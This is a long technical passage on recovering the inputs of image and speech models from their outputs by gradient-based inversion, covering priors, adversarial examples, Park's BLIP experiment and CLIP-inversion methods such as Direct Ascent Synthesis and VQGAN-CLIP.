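# Recovering the inputs of image and speech models from their outputs by optimisation

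## What it means to recover an input from an output

Inversion is the search for an input that makes a fixed, trained model give a chosen output. A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture, and inversion starts from the picture and looks for a prompt that produces it. A speech synthesiser turns a sentence into a recording, and inversion starts from the recording and looks for the sentence, or for the voice that the synthesiser imitated. Some people use inversion to try to recover a prompt that its writer sells and has not published, or to find the settings that produced a picture. Researchers also use it to find out what a model responds to, or whether its outputs reveal personal data.

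Such a search can find an input that gives the right output but makes no sense to a person. Park (2025), in *Investigating the Invertibility of Multimodal Latent Spaces*, started from random pixels and adjusted them until a captioning model gave exactly the caption "a red apple on a wooden table", but to a person the image looked nothing like that. Even an input that does make sense to a person may differ from the one originally used.

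### The models and their inputs

The models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on examples. A network handles text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Whole texts, images and sounds can have embeddings too.

A captioner takes an image and gives a sentence that describes it. Park used BLIP, which takes images of 384 by 384 pixels.

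OpenAI's CLIP model has one part that computes an embedding for an image and another that computes an embedding for a text. Training pushed the embeddings of matching images and captions towards the same direction, so the cosine of the angle between an image embedding and a text embedding, called the CLIP similarity, is a rough score of how well the image and text match.

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with a grid of random numbers, the starting noise, and removing noise from it step by step, with the prompt guiding every step. The picture depends on both the prompt and the starting noise, so the same prompt with different noise gives a different picture. A random number generator produces the starting noise from a single number, the seed. FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion weights, works on a closely related principle.

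A speech recogniser turns sound into text. OpenAI's Whisper-Large-V3 takes as input a log-mel spectrogram rather than the sound wave itself. The spectrogram is a grid with a column for each short moment and a row for each band of frequencies, and each cell gives the loudness in that band at that moment on a logarithmic scale. "Mel" refers to the spacing of the bands, which follows how people hear pitch. For a 30-second clip, the grid has 128 rows and 3,000 columns, or 384,000 numbers. It leaves out the exact timing of the waves within each band, so turning a spectrogram back into sound requires another program to estimate that timing.

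A speech synthesiser goes the other way, from text to sound. Resemble AI's Chatterbox produces 24,000 sound values for each second of speech. Synthesisers often accept a short recording of a speaker as a second input and imitate that voice.

### The search written as a formula

Let f stand for the trained model, x for an input, and y for the target, the output that the recovered input should reproduce. A loss L measures how far one output lies from another. In Park's formulation, inversion looks for the input x̂ at which the loss is smallest:

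x̂ = the x that minimises L(f(x), y)

The loss depends on the kind of output. For a caption or a transcript, Park used cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the target's words a low probability. For a picture, he used the average squared difference between pixels.

Gradient descent is the usual way to carry out the search. The gradient, written ∇, lists for every number in the input how steeply the loss would rise if that number grew a little. Moving every number a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss:

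new x = old x − η ∇L(f(old x), y)

Here η is the step size. Inversion uses the same arithmetic as training but changes the input instead of the weights, which stay fixed. *The Algorithm* (1995), a page from the manual for the neural-network simulator SNNS, lists the steps. The program feeds in a starting pattern, computes the output, compares it with the target, and carries the error back through the network to the input. It then changes the input and repeats the process until the output is within a preset distance of the target.

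The formula for the stopping rule depends only on the output, not on the input that somebody actually used.

### Two numbers that add up to five

A toy model adds two numbers, f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2. One person gives it the input (1, 4) and publishes the output, 5. Another person, who knows the model and the output, tries to recover the input by gradient descent on the squared error (x1 + x2 − 5)².

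The slope of this error is 2(x1 + x2 − 5) for both numbers, so each step moves both by the same amount. From (0, 0), with a step size of 0.1, the search passes through (1, 1), (1.6, 1.6) and (1.96, 1.96) and settles at (2.5, 2.5). From (4, 0), the sum is short by 1, so the search adds 0.5 to each number and settles at (4.5, 0.5). Both answers have zero error, but neither is the original input. Further steps would not change them, because the slope there is also zero.

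Descent changes the sum but does not change the difference x1 − x2. It stays at 0 in one run and at 4 in the other, whereas in the original pair it is −3. A search that started from (0, 3) would end at the original pair, (1, 4), but choosing that start requires information that the output does not contain.

The same thing happens with any number of unknowns as long as the model is linear. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) shows that in linear regression with more unknowns than equations, gradient descent does not change the part of the starting point that the data leave unconstrained. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) adds that such a problem has infinitely many solutions, and that descent from a suitable start, such as zero, reaches the one closest to zero. This is why the search from (0, 0) found (2.5, 2.5), which is about 3.54 from the origin, instead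 of the true pair, which is about 4.12 away. Both works treat the weights as the unknowns, but the algebra is the same when the unknowns are inputs.

Real networks are not linear and keep no such quantity fixed, but the recovered input still depends on the starting point. *Inversion of multilayer nets* (Linden and Kindermann, 1989) reported that the answer is not unique and varies with the starting point. *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (Lu, Kita and Nishikawa, 1999) called the answers "random inversions", because the starting point mostly determines them and is usually random.

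The search lacks a prior, meaning any constraint or additional trained model that would keep it among plausible inputs. For example, many pairs of numbers sum to 5. If we knew that the second number was four times the first, only (1, 4) would remain. If we instead believed that the two numbers were equal, only (2.5, 2.5) would remain, and it would fit the output just as perfectly. A prior always narrows the choice, but it leads to the right answer only if it is true.

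There is more than one way to build in a prior. Lu and colleagues considered only inputs that give the target exactly and took the one nearest to a chosen reference point. Others had added a penalty to the loss for distance from the reference point, and Lu and colleagues objected that the penalty pulls the search away from the inputs that fit. Finding two numbers that add up to 5 supports their objection. With (0, 3) as the reference point and equal weight on the squared error and the squared distance, the minimum lies near (0.67, 3.67), which adds up to 4.33. With a weight of one hundredth on the distance, the sum is 4.99. The penalty can therefore work, but somebody has to choose its weight, and a larger weight favours plausibility over fit.

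Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied the penalty form to image-recognition networks. They took the numbers a network computes from a photograph and searched for an image that yields the same numbers, with two penalties on unnatural images. One penalty keeps pixel values within a normal range. The other, total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth patches. Its stronger form also blurs edges.

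Nobody can write down exactly what makes an image natural, so these penalties are crude approximations. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) replaces them with a second network, which is trained to turn the numbers back into images and learns its prior from the training images. This network takes about 5 milliseconds per image and needs no search. However, a learned prior can add convincing detail that the target never determined, which makes the result look better without bringing it any closer to the original.

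### Three obstacles

Many different inputs can give the same output. A single-layer network that computes ten scores, one per digit, from a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and ten outputs, so the pixels can change in at least 774 independent directions without affecting the scores. The set of all such changes is called the null space. Rossen's 1990 paper *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks* uses this to turn one known inverse into others by adding anything from the null space. Deep networks behave similarly. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed five visibly different images from the 1,000 numbers that an image-recognition network computes just before its final probabilities, and all five were practically equivalent to the network.

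*A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (2025) describes inverting a network as usually ill-posed. This means that several inputs may fit the output, the recovered input may change sharply when the output changes slightly, or no input may fit at all. For example, a photograph that no model generated may have no prompt that reproduces it.

*Most possible inputs are not natural inputs.* A picture with randomly chosen pixels is almost always static, and photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids. Training determines what a model does with photographs, and its outputs for other pixel grids are a by-product. Gradient descent follows the falling loss, whether or not it leads to an input that looks like a photograph.

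In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) took each digit in turn and searched for images that a digit classifier would assign to it with a probability of at least 0.9, and to every other digit with a probability of at most 0.1. They found such images for all five networks, two of which were modern transformers that classified 95.7% and 99.8% of real test digits correctly. The images somewhat resembled digits for the single-layer network but looked like noise for the other four, and those for the most accurate network looked the most random.

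The researchers show that noise-like inputs with near-perfect scores exist even for very accurate classifiers, and that a search without a prior can find them. Their experiment is too small to show that better networks accept worse images. They compared the images by eye, deliberately added random null-space noise for three of the networks, and started from random images with no prior for the two transformers.

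*Text is discrete.* Gradient descent makes small changes, but there is no token a third of the way from "apple" to "table". One solution is to adjust the embeddings instead of the tokens. This produces a soft prompt, whose embeddings need not match any token. A hard prompt consists of real tokens, so a person can read it and type it into another program.

For a ten-token prompt, Park's version of FLUX.1-dev takes 4,096 numbers per token and another 768 that summarise the whole prompt, 41,728 in all. A search over soft prompts can give each number any value, but real prompts correspond to only isolated points in that space. A soft prompt can therefore reproduce a picture well without being close to any sentence. A search over hard prompts avoids this problem, but it has to swap one discrete token for another, and the gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of each swap.

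### Adversarial examples

Noise that a classifier labels as a 7 is an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model misjudges it, although a person sees or hears little change, or no meaning at all. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards institute NIST, defines the term a little more narrowly, as a modified sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave.

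An early paper on the subject, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), showed that imperceptible noise can change the class that a network assigns to an image. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial attack as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change δ to an input x that makes the model give the wrong output for x + δ. If the attacker wants a particular wrong output, they minimise the loss between the model's output and the chosen one, which is the same loss as in inversion.

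An adversarial attack starts from a real photograph or recording and stays close to it, whereas inversion can start from any input and move any distance from it. Without a prior, inversion can therefore easily produce adversarial examples by accident.

Mahendran and Vedaldi saw no contradiction in a network holding enough information to reconstruct a photograph even though very little noise can fool it. The noise that fools networks is fine-grained and highly structured, and it hardly ever occurs in natural images. A search restricted to natural-looking images mostly avoids it, which is one more reason the prior matters so much.

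### Whether a picture has room for its prompt

A picture is large enough to hold the prompt that produced it, so the size of the output does not prevent recovery. FLUX.1 processes prompts partly with a language model called T5, whose vocabulary has 32,128 tokens. Each token carries at most log₂ 32,128 ≈ 14.97 bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice, so ten tokens carry at most about 150 bits. They carry fewer in practice, because most sequences of tokens are not anything a person would write.

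A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has three colour values per pixel and 8 bits per value:

256 × 256 × 3 × 8 = 1,572,864 bits

The picture can hold about ten thousand times as much information as the prompt, but that does not prove that it contains the prompt. Two prompts can produce the same picture if the model ignores the word that differs between them, and the picture also depends on the starting noise. The difference in capacity shows only that lack of space cannot explain a failure to recover the prompt. It does not make the search easy, because there are about 10⁴⁵ sequences of ten tokens, far too many to try one by one.

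Captioners and speech recognisers, by contrast, produce outputs that hold far less information than their inputs. A caption has about ten tokens and an image has more than a million bits, so an enormous number of images must share each caption. No method can tell from the caption alone which of those images produced it. Inversion can at most find an image that fits the caption, or a recording that gives the right transcript.

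### What counts as success

Three standards apply to a recovered input, and published results do not always keep them apart.

- **Textual alignment**: a model or an automatic score judges that an image or sound matches a given text.
- **Perceptual coherence**: a person can recognise the image, sound or text as meaningful.
- **Recovery of the original**: the input found is the one that somebody actually used, or agrees with it in the parts that matter.

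Textual alignment is the easiest to measure and the easiest to overrate. If it is scored with the same model that the search ran on, a good score shows little more than that the optimisation worked. It is better to score it with a model that was not used in the search. When the target is a picture or a recording, the corresponding check is how closely the model's new output matches the old one.

People have to judge perceptual coherence by looking and listening, and automatic scores can only approximate their judgement. It is also the standard on which a prior can most easily make results seem better than they are, since a strong image generator makes almost anything look like a photograph.

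Checking whether a method has recovered the original input requires having that input. Researchers have it because they generate the target output themselves, but someone who has only found an image on the internet usually cannot check the result. How closely the recovered input must match the original depends on the purpose. Someone stealing a prompt may need only the words that set the style, while a seed that is off by one is useless because it produces entirely different noise.

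Textual alignment, perceptual coherence and recovery do not guarantee one another. Park's apple image has textual alignment without perceptual coherence. A fluent prompt such as "a piece of fruit on an old desk" might produce much the same picture even though the original prompt was different, which would be coherence without recovery. The original input can also be incoherent, since starting noise has no meaning to a person and many people write prompts as strings of keywords.

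### Access to the model

Gradient descent through a model requires its weights, which the searcher has with white-box access. With black-box access, the searcher sees only the model's outputs, like an ordinary customer of an online service. Vassilev and colleagues list a similar capability, query access, which is the ability to send inputs to a trained model and obtain its predictions or generations.

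With black-box access, the search needs many more queries to the model. One could estimate the gradient by slightly changing one input value at a time and watching the output, but a 256 by 256 colour picture has 196,608 values, so a single step would take about that many queries. Attackers have found methods that need fewer. Kapoor and colleagues describe genetic algorithms, which vary the most successful inputs and keep the best, and surrogate models, whose internals the attacker can access and which respond similarly enough to the hidden model to stand in for it. An attacker could also train an inverse network, which learns from pairs of inputs and outputs and doesn't need the original model's gradients. Park could run the search directly partly because the four models he inverted all have public weights.

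### Where the method comes from, and the other "model inversion"

The idea is about as old as the modern way of training networks. Alexander Linden, an early developer of network inversion, posted a short history of it to an internet newsgroup (*Re: Network Inversion*, 1992). The earliest paper he had found was Williams's *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error* (1986). Williams took a much simplified version of NETtalk, a network that turns spelling into pronunciation, and ran it backwards to try to spell words from their sounds.

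Linden and Jörg Kindermann arrived at the method independently, and their 1990 article, "Inversion of Neural Networks by Gradient Descent", became a standard reference. They applied it to networks that recognise handwritten digits. According to *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction* (2024), the networks classified new digits well but often failed to reject counterexamples such as random patterns. Pattichis and colleagues found the same weakness 36 years later in far more powerful networks.

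The phrase "model inversion" has two meanings. Park uses it for the search defined above, which looks for the input behind a particular output, such as a prompt that somebody typed. In the privacy literature, it refers to an attack on the training data. Kapoor and colleagues define it as an attempt to reconstruct the data from which a model learned, and the NIST report lists such attacks under "data reconstruction". This kind of attack looks for people or records in the training data and does not need a particular output to start from. "Training-data inversion" is a clearer name for it. The mathematics can be identical, since an attacker may also run gradient descent on an input to reconstruct a face that the model learned, but success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

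## Captioning and matching models used to produce images from text

Inversion can produce images from captioning models such as BLIP and matching models such as CLIP, although neither kind was built to generate them. Researchers disagree about what these images show. Park concluded from experiments with a captioner that such models cannot generate anything meaningful, but others have obtained recognisable images of volcanoes, flags and city streets from CLIP.

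### Park's preprint

Siwoo Park is the only author of the preprint, dated 27 August 2025. It lists no journal or conference and shows no sign of peer review. Park inverted the captioner BLIP, the image generator FLUX.1-dev, the speech recogniser Whisper-Large-V3 and the speech synthesiser Chatterbox.

Park hypothesised that gradient descent would run each model's task in reverse, at least far enough for the output to match the target, but that the recovered inputs would not consistently make sense to a person. Park's reason was that training shapes a model's internal representations only for the forward task. Park interprets all four experiments as confirming the hypothesis. BLIP is the easiest case to judge because anyone can look at the resulting picture.

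### BLIP run backwards

At BLIP's input size of 384 by 384 pixels, a colour picture gives the search 442,368 numbers to adjust. The target was the caption "a red apple on a wooden table", and the loss was cross-entropy, which for a caption of n words is

L(x) = −[log p(w₁ | x) + log p(w₂ | w₁, x) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, x)]

Here p is the probability that BLIP assigns to each word of the target, given the picture x and the words before it. The loss is about 0.74 if each of the seven words has a probability of 0.9, and about 32 if each has a probability of 0.01. The formula has no term for whether the picture looks natural, so Park's search had no prior.

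Park ran the search four times. Two runs started from Gaussian noise, which is random pixel values drawn from a bell curve, and two started from a picture that BLIP captioned as bananas on a wooden table. From each start, one run used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size separately for every number. The other used AdamW, which also shrinks every adjusted number slightly towards zero at each step. BLIP gave these captions during the two Adam runs:

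| Step | Start from noise | Start from the banana picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "this is an image of a television screen with a red background" | "there is a bunch of bananas sitting on a wooden table" |
| 10 | "an image of a green background with small squares" | the same |
| 100 | "a red apple on a wooden table" | "a red apple on a wooden table" |
| 1,000 | the same | the same |
| 10,000 | the same | "a red strawberry on a wooden table" |

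The AdamW runs went almost the same way, except that both still had the target caption at step 10,000. Every run therefore reached the target caption within 100 steps, but Park calls the images a complete failure to the eye, including those from runs that began with fruit on a wooden table and only had to change the fruit. Another 9,900 steps did not help, as one would expect, because once the target words are very likely, changing the image can barely lower the loss.

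Park does not explain why the caption changed to a strawberry. A plausible reason is that the picture contains no visible apple, so a small further change in the pixels can switch the caption from one red fruit to another. Each setting was run only once, so the results can't show whether AdamW prevented the same drift or the difference was due to chance.

Park also scored pictures with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP similarity. This is an outside check because the search ran on BLIP. Over 1,000 steps, the score rose from 0.2079 to 0.2165 for simple objects, from 0.2083 to 0.2116 for captions with several entities, and from 0.2471 to 0.2538 for abstract concepts. The starting score for abstract concepts was higher than the final score for simple objects.

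*Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training* (Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an average CLIP similarity of 0.12 between photographs and randomly assigned prompts, and of 0.31 when each prompt is given the closest of 1,000 photographs. A gain of less than 0.01 is tiny compared with that difference, although the paper may have used a different version of CLIP or a different scaling. Even textual alignment therefore holds only when BLIP is used to measure it.

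The evidence is weak in places. Park gives one CLIPScore per category and step, without the number of images or any measure of spread, so the small rises could be due to chance. No panel of viewers rated the pictures. Still, there is little doubt about the main finding, because it agrees with what researchers have seen in other networks since the 1980s and has a good explanation.

### Why the search ends in noise

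To a first approximation, the change in a model's score is a sum over all pixel values, in which each value contributes its gradient gᵢ times the amount δᵢ by which it changes. Suppose that no value may change by more than ε. The best choice is then to move every value by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient, which raises the score by

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

This sum has one term for each value in the picture. The common versions of CLIP take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. If the gradients averaged 0.0005 in size (an invented figure), changing every value by 1/255 of the brightness range would raise the CLIP similarity by about 0.3. Hardly anyone would notice a change that small. The approximation fails for larger steps, but the formula shows how a great many invisible changes can add up to a large effect.

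For an apple to appear, thousands of neighbouring pixels have to turn red together, with a curved edge around them, and the score may barely change until much of this is in place. Gradient descent on separate pixels makes whichever changes improve the score immediately, and these usually form a fine-grained pattern that looks like static to a person.

The single step in the formula is the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, tried it on CLIP. One step from a natural photograph produced an image that looked almost identical but had a much higher CLIP similarity to the chosen text.

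The same thing happened in a search that did have a prior. Liu and colleagues used BigGAN, a generator network that turns a short list of numbers (a latent code) into a picture. They started with a code that produced a dog and searched for one whose picture best matched "A photo of a cat". The CLIP similarity rose, but the dog only changed colour a little. BigGAN can draw cats, but the search stopped at a code near the dog's that raised the score.

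AugCLIP addresses this by replacing the similarity for one picture with the average over many copies of it, each randomly recoloured, shifted, resized or missing a patch. To score well, a fine pattern that fools CLIP must still work on most of the copies, whereas a cat remains recognisable in all of them. Optimising the averaged score soon turned the dog into a white cat. Raising the averaged score also raised the ordinary CLIP similarity by about as much, but raising the ordinary similarity did not raise the averaged score.

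Lao Beyer and colleagues measured how misleading a matching model's score can be for such images. They optimised raw pixels for CLIP similarity and scored the result with SigLIP, another matching model, which was not used in the search. The CLIP similarity rose from 0.12 to 0.59, far above the 0.31 of well-matched photographs, but the SigLIP score rose only from −16.2 to −14.4. A search with a strong prior reached −0.3 on SigLIP but only 0.36 on CLIP, so ranking by CLIP similarity alone would have favoured the static from the raw-pixel search.

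### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, kept both CLIP and gradient-based search. What they changed was the set of numbers that the search adjusts. Instead of one grid of pixels, it adjusts a stack of grids of different sizes, from 1 by 1 up to 224 by 224. The program enlarges every grid to full size, adds them all up, and squeezes the sum into the range of valid pixel values:

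I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ resize₂₂₄(Pᵣ))

In this formula, Pᵣ is the grid with r rows and r columns, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). The 1 by 1 grid sets the overall colour of the picture, an 8 by 8 grid can place a dark hill under a bright sky, and the largest grids add texture. The search changes all the grids at the same time.

For example, four grey pixels in a row might have score gradients of 4, −2, 4 and −2. These combine a smooth part, which brightens every pixel by 1, with an alternating part of +3 and −3. A search on separate pixels changes them in proportion to these gradients, so the alternating pattern is three times as strong as the smooth change. A second layer could consist of one number that brightens all four pixels equally. Its gradient is the sum of the four, which is 4 because the alternating parts cancel. Moving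 both layers changes the pixels by 8, 2, 8 and 2. The smooth part has grown from 1 to 5, while the alternating part is still 3.

A real stack repeats this at every scale, so broad shapes form quickly and fine static forms more slowly. Static is still possible, because the 224 by 224 grid alone could draw any adversarial pattern. The stack changes the route the search takes through the set of possible pictures, but not the set itself. As in the example of two numbers that add up to five, the route determines which of many solutions the search reaches. Fort and Whitaker say that they have no complete theory of why this works so well.

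The layers also need help from augmentations, the random alterations that Liu and colleagues had used. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, a paper from 2024 on the same problem, writes the general form as

maximise cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) + Reg(x)

where V and T compute the embeddings of image and text, p is the prompt, A is a random alteration that changes at each step, and Reg stands for penalties on unnatural images. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) treats the alterations as a prior in their own right: if a picture shows a bird, an altered copy should show a bird too.

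Fort and Whitaker found that two simple alterations were enough. They shifted the picture at random by up to 56 pixels in each direction and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. They worked on a canvas of 336 by 336 pixels to leave room for the shifts, then cropped it to the middle at the end. Each step averaged over 32 altered copies and three versions of CLIP. A picture took 100 steps, which run in seconds on one graphics processor. Using three versions of CLIP improved the pictures only marginally over using one.

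Their comparison of three set-ups bears most directly on Park's result. Optimising the pixels directly gave the usual adversarial patterns. With the alterations and the three CLIP models, some structure appeared, but the image was not coherent. A natural-looking image emerged only when they added the stack of grids. The scoring models were not trained further between set-ups, so the plain pixel search cannot have failed because CLIP lacked visual knowledge.

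The published pictures include 18 varied scenes and styles, four versions of a volcanic eruption in Iceland, four of Cambridge on a winter night, and national flags that are imperfect but easy to recognise. Producing them took some manual guidance. CLIP responds to text in a picture as well as to objects, so a search can raise the score by writing the prompt in the image. To discourage this, Fort and Whitaker subtracted from the score a fraction of the image's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". They did the same with "multiple exposure" to keep images from overlapping, and in some cases added terms for attractive lighting.

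A picture's power spectrum records how much of its contrast lies in broad shapes and how much in fine detail. In photographs, the power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles across the picture. Doubling the frequency therefore cuts the power to about a quarter, whereas pixel static has equal power at all frequencies. A picture from Direct Ascent Synthesis followed the 1/f² curve closely. This confirms that the method suppresses static, but it is little evidence about the picture's content, since random cloudy patterns can have the same spectrum.

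The method can also start from an existing picture's CLIP embedding instead of a prompt. The embedding has 512 numbers, about 300 times fewer than the picture's 150,528. Two reconstructions from the same embedding recovered the picture's main objects, colours and layout, but differed in the details. When the target is a text, there is no original picture to recover, so the four Icelandic eruptions are just four images that fit the prompt.

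The main weakness of the work is that Fort and Whitaker present images without measuring their quality, either through viewer ratings or with a model outside the search. They acknowledge that the quality varies between runs and between prompts. Some versions of CLIP produced particularly poor images, and they could not find out why.

### Borrowing a generator, or retraining CLIP

People had been using CLIP to generate images for several years by then. The best-known method, VQGAN-CLIP, had been public since April 2021, and Crowson, Biderman and colleagues later described it in *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022). It searches the latent code of VQGAN rather than the pixels. VQGAN is a network that compresses an image into a grid of codes and then rebuilds the image from them, so every result of the search passes through a network that learned to produce image-like textures.

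At each of 400 steps, the program rebuilds the picture, makes many randomly cropped, flipped, tilted and recoloured copies, and measures how far their CLIP embeddings lie from that of the prompt. It then carries the gradient back through CLIP and VQGAN to the latent code. The full loss is

L = L_CLIP + α × (average of the squared latent values)

The second term pulls unneeded parts of the code towards zero. Crowson and colleagues found that the pictures had patches of unwanted texture without this term, even with the random alterations.

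The researchers also asked people to rate how well pictures matched their prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6 over twelve prompts, against 2.7 for minDALL-E and 2.3 and 3.3 for two versions of GLIDE, all purpose-built generators of the time. The researchers used the best of five pictures from each rival but the first picture from their own method, which favoured the rivals. However, they chose the prompts themselves and told the raters to put the match with the prompt above image quality. The ratings are good evidence that people recognised what the prompts asked for, but not that the pictures looked realistic.

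Pictures optimised against CLIP need to be scored with a separate model, even when a pretrained generator produces them. Liu and colleagues tested pictures made from 30,000 captions by having a retrieval model pick the right caption out of 100. With BigSleep, an earlier program that searches BigGAN's codes for CLIP similarity, CLIP picked the right caption 92% of the time, but a separate retrieval model did so only 29% of the time. FuseDream combined AugCLIP with a better choice of starting points: it drew 10,000 random codes, kept the best few and searched over mixtures of them. One of its settings reached 98% with CLIP and 66% with the separate model, while real photographs scored 83% and 69%. FuseDream's pictures therefore scored close to photographs with the separate model but well above them with CLIP, and part of that lead must come from optimising against CLIP.

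Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, took the opposite approach and changed CLIP. Their method is adversarial training. For every training image, the program first looks for the small change that most reduces the match with the correct caption. It then adjusts CLIP's image network so that even the damaged image matches its caption well:

minimise over the weights, the sum over all pairs of [max over small δ of L(image + δ, caption)]

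They limited δ to a length of 1.5, an average of about 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel value. After this training, invisible patterns have less influence on the score, and raising the score requires changes a person can see. The researchers call gradients that produce such changes "perceptually aligned".

In one test, Ganz and Elad separated the effect of the gradients from that of random alterations. They used CLIPDraw, a program that draws with curved strokes and moves them to raise the CLIP similarity. With the alterations switched off, they made 100 drawings and used another CLIP-family model, which had not guided the drawing, to match each one to one of 100 prompts. It chose the right prompt for 1% of the drawings made with ordinary CLIP, no better than guessing, and for 32% of those made with the retrained version. With the alterations switched on, the figures were 70% and 72%.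 By this measure, the alterations provide most of the benefit of retraining, but matching with a second model still showed a clear advantage for the retrained version, 52% against 31%.

Ganz and Elad also optimised pixels directly, without a generator. They started from a blurry image that already suited the prompt somewhat, and kept the random alterations. For 100 captions, a separate CLIP model gave their pictures a higher average score than those from VQGAN-CLIP, 36.8 against 33.4. But their Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures lie from those of real photographs, was 42.3, worse than the 27.5 of OpenAI's 2021 DALL-E and the 12.2 of GLIDE. The pictures were colourful and recognisable but did not look much like photographs.

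*Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) takes the need for random alterations as evidence that even the retrained model's gradients do not carry enough information to make a realistic image from a single view. CLIPAG is also limited as evidence about ordinary recognition models, because its image network has different weights from the original CLIP's. Good pictures from it show what CLIP can become after brief retraining.

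### Work since 2025

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) showed this contrast more clearly by optimising random images to match a text, using both ordinary and adversarially trained CLIP models. The ordinary models produced mostly noise, while the adversarially trained ones produced clearly recognisable features of the thing described. Images optimised to match another image's embedding were more realistic than those optimised to match a text. The paper suggests the "modality gap" as a possible cause. Although CLIP's training aligns images with captions, their embeddings stay in separate regions, so a text embedding lies where no real image does.

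D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues presented a method closely related to Direct Ascent Synthesis in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. The method keeps CLIP frozen and uses no trained generator. It optimises the weights of a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so those weights encode the whole picture. According to D'Orazio and colleagues, different layers of the network handle different spatial frequencies, which makes the picture develop from coarse to fine. They also rotate the text embeddings towards the image embeddings to narrow the modality gap. Their examples include Machu Picchu in mist, Prague castle and a bowl of oranges. Fort and Whitaker's result is less likely to be a quirk of their set-up now that a second group has produced recognisable pictures from an unmodified CLIP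 with another coarse-to-fine method.

Other work has continued to use trained components. *Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion* (2025) inverts CLIP to replace a part of a text-to-image system that normally needs its own training. Lao Beyer and colleagues updated the idea behind VQGAN-CLIP with a network that compresses an image into 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. At 12 bits per token, this is 384 bits per image, so the part of the network that rebuilds the picture has to supply nearly all of the detail. The search adjusts the tokens to raise the CLIP similarity and takes about 7 seconds per image on a high-end graphics processor.

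Giving the search more freedom raised the CLIP similarity but made the pictures less like photographs, as measured by the Fréchet distance. With 32 tokens, the similarity was 0.39 and the distance 15.1. With 128 tokens from a larger vocabulary, the similarity rose to 0.42, but the distance worsened to 22.3. Letting the search use values between the vocabulary's entries had the same effect, with a similarity of 0.43 and a distance of 17.1. Optimising raw pixels, which gives the most freedom, produced a distance of 262.

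### "No capacity for generative tasks"

Park concludes that models built for captioning or speech recognition "show no capacity for generative tasks". Park writes in the same passage that optimisation does not make a model's output match the target. This contradicts Park's own results, in which BLIP gave the exact caption within 100 steps. The abstract correctly reports that the outputs match the targets but the inputs are meaningless.

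The BLIP experiment is too narrow to support the general claim. Park tried one kind of search, descent on raw pixels with no prior. That search also fails on CLIP, where a better one succeeds, so a failure may be due to the search as much as the model. Park has shown only that an image can score well under a captioner without being meaningful, and that changing the optimiser or starting from a real picture does not fix this.

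One could object in Park's defence that the priors do the drawing, and that the recognition model merely steers. How strong this objection is depends on where the prior comes from:

| Work | What the search adjusts | Trained network that draws the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Park | pixels | none |
| Crowson and colleagues | latent code | VQGAN |
| Liu and colleagues | latent code | BigGAN |
| Lao Beyer and colleagues | 32 tokens | decoder of the compression network |
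| Ganz and Elad | pixels | none, but CLIP retrained |
| Fort and Whitaker | stack of grids | none |
| D’Orazio and colleagues | weights of a small network | none |

The objection is fair for methods that use VQGAN, BigGAN or a decoder. Those networks also learned from large numbers of images, so the finished picture does not show how much of a castle came from CLIP. The objection does not apply to Direct Ascent Synthesis, where CLIP is the only part trained on images and must therefore supply the visual knowledge. The stack of grids favours broad shapes over static, but it holds no information about volcanoes or the Swiss flag.

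Fort and Whitaker overreach when they write that every discriminative model (one that labels or scores inputs instead of producing them) contains "the seeds of a generative model". Their text-to-image results come only from CLIP models, some of which did badly. CLIP may also be unusually easy to invert. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) reconstructed images from the internal features of several networks, using a diffusion model as the prior, and found CLIP much easier to invert than an image classifier at the same depth. The paper suggests that CLIP may keep more of the original image because it has to serve many different tasks.

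BLIP's training differs from CLIP's, and its loss here rewards particular words in a particular order, so success with CLIP does not guarantee success with BLIP. A fairly simple experiment could test this by repeating Park's search with the same target caption and frozen BLIP, but adjusting Fort and Whitaker's stack of grids instead of the pixels and adding their random shifts and noise. People who do not know the caption would then say what they see, and SigLIP or another outside model would score how well the image matches the caption. If people named an apple, Park's explanation would fail for the model that prompted it. If they still saw static, the explanation would have its first real support, though only for one captioner and not for recognition models in general.

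## Text embeddings fitted to an image from FLUX.1

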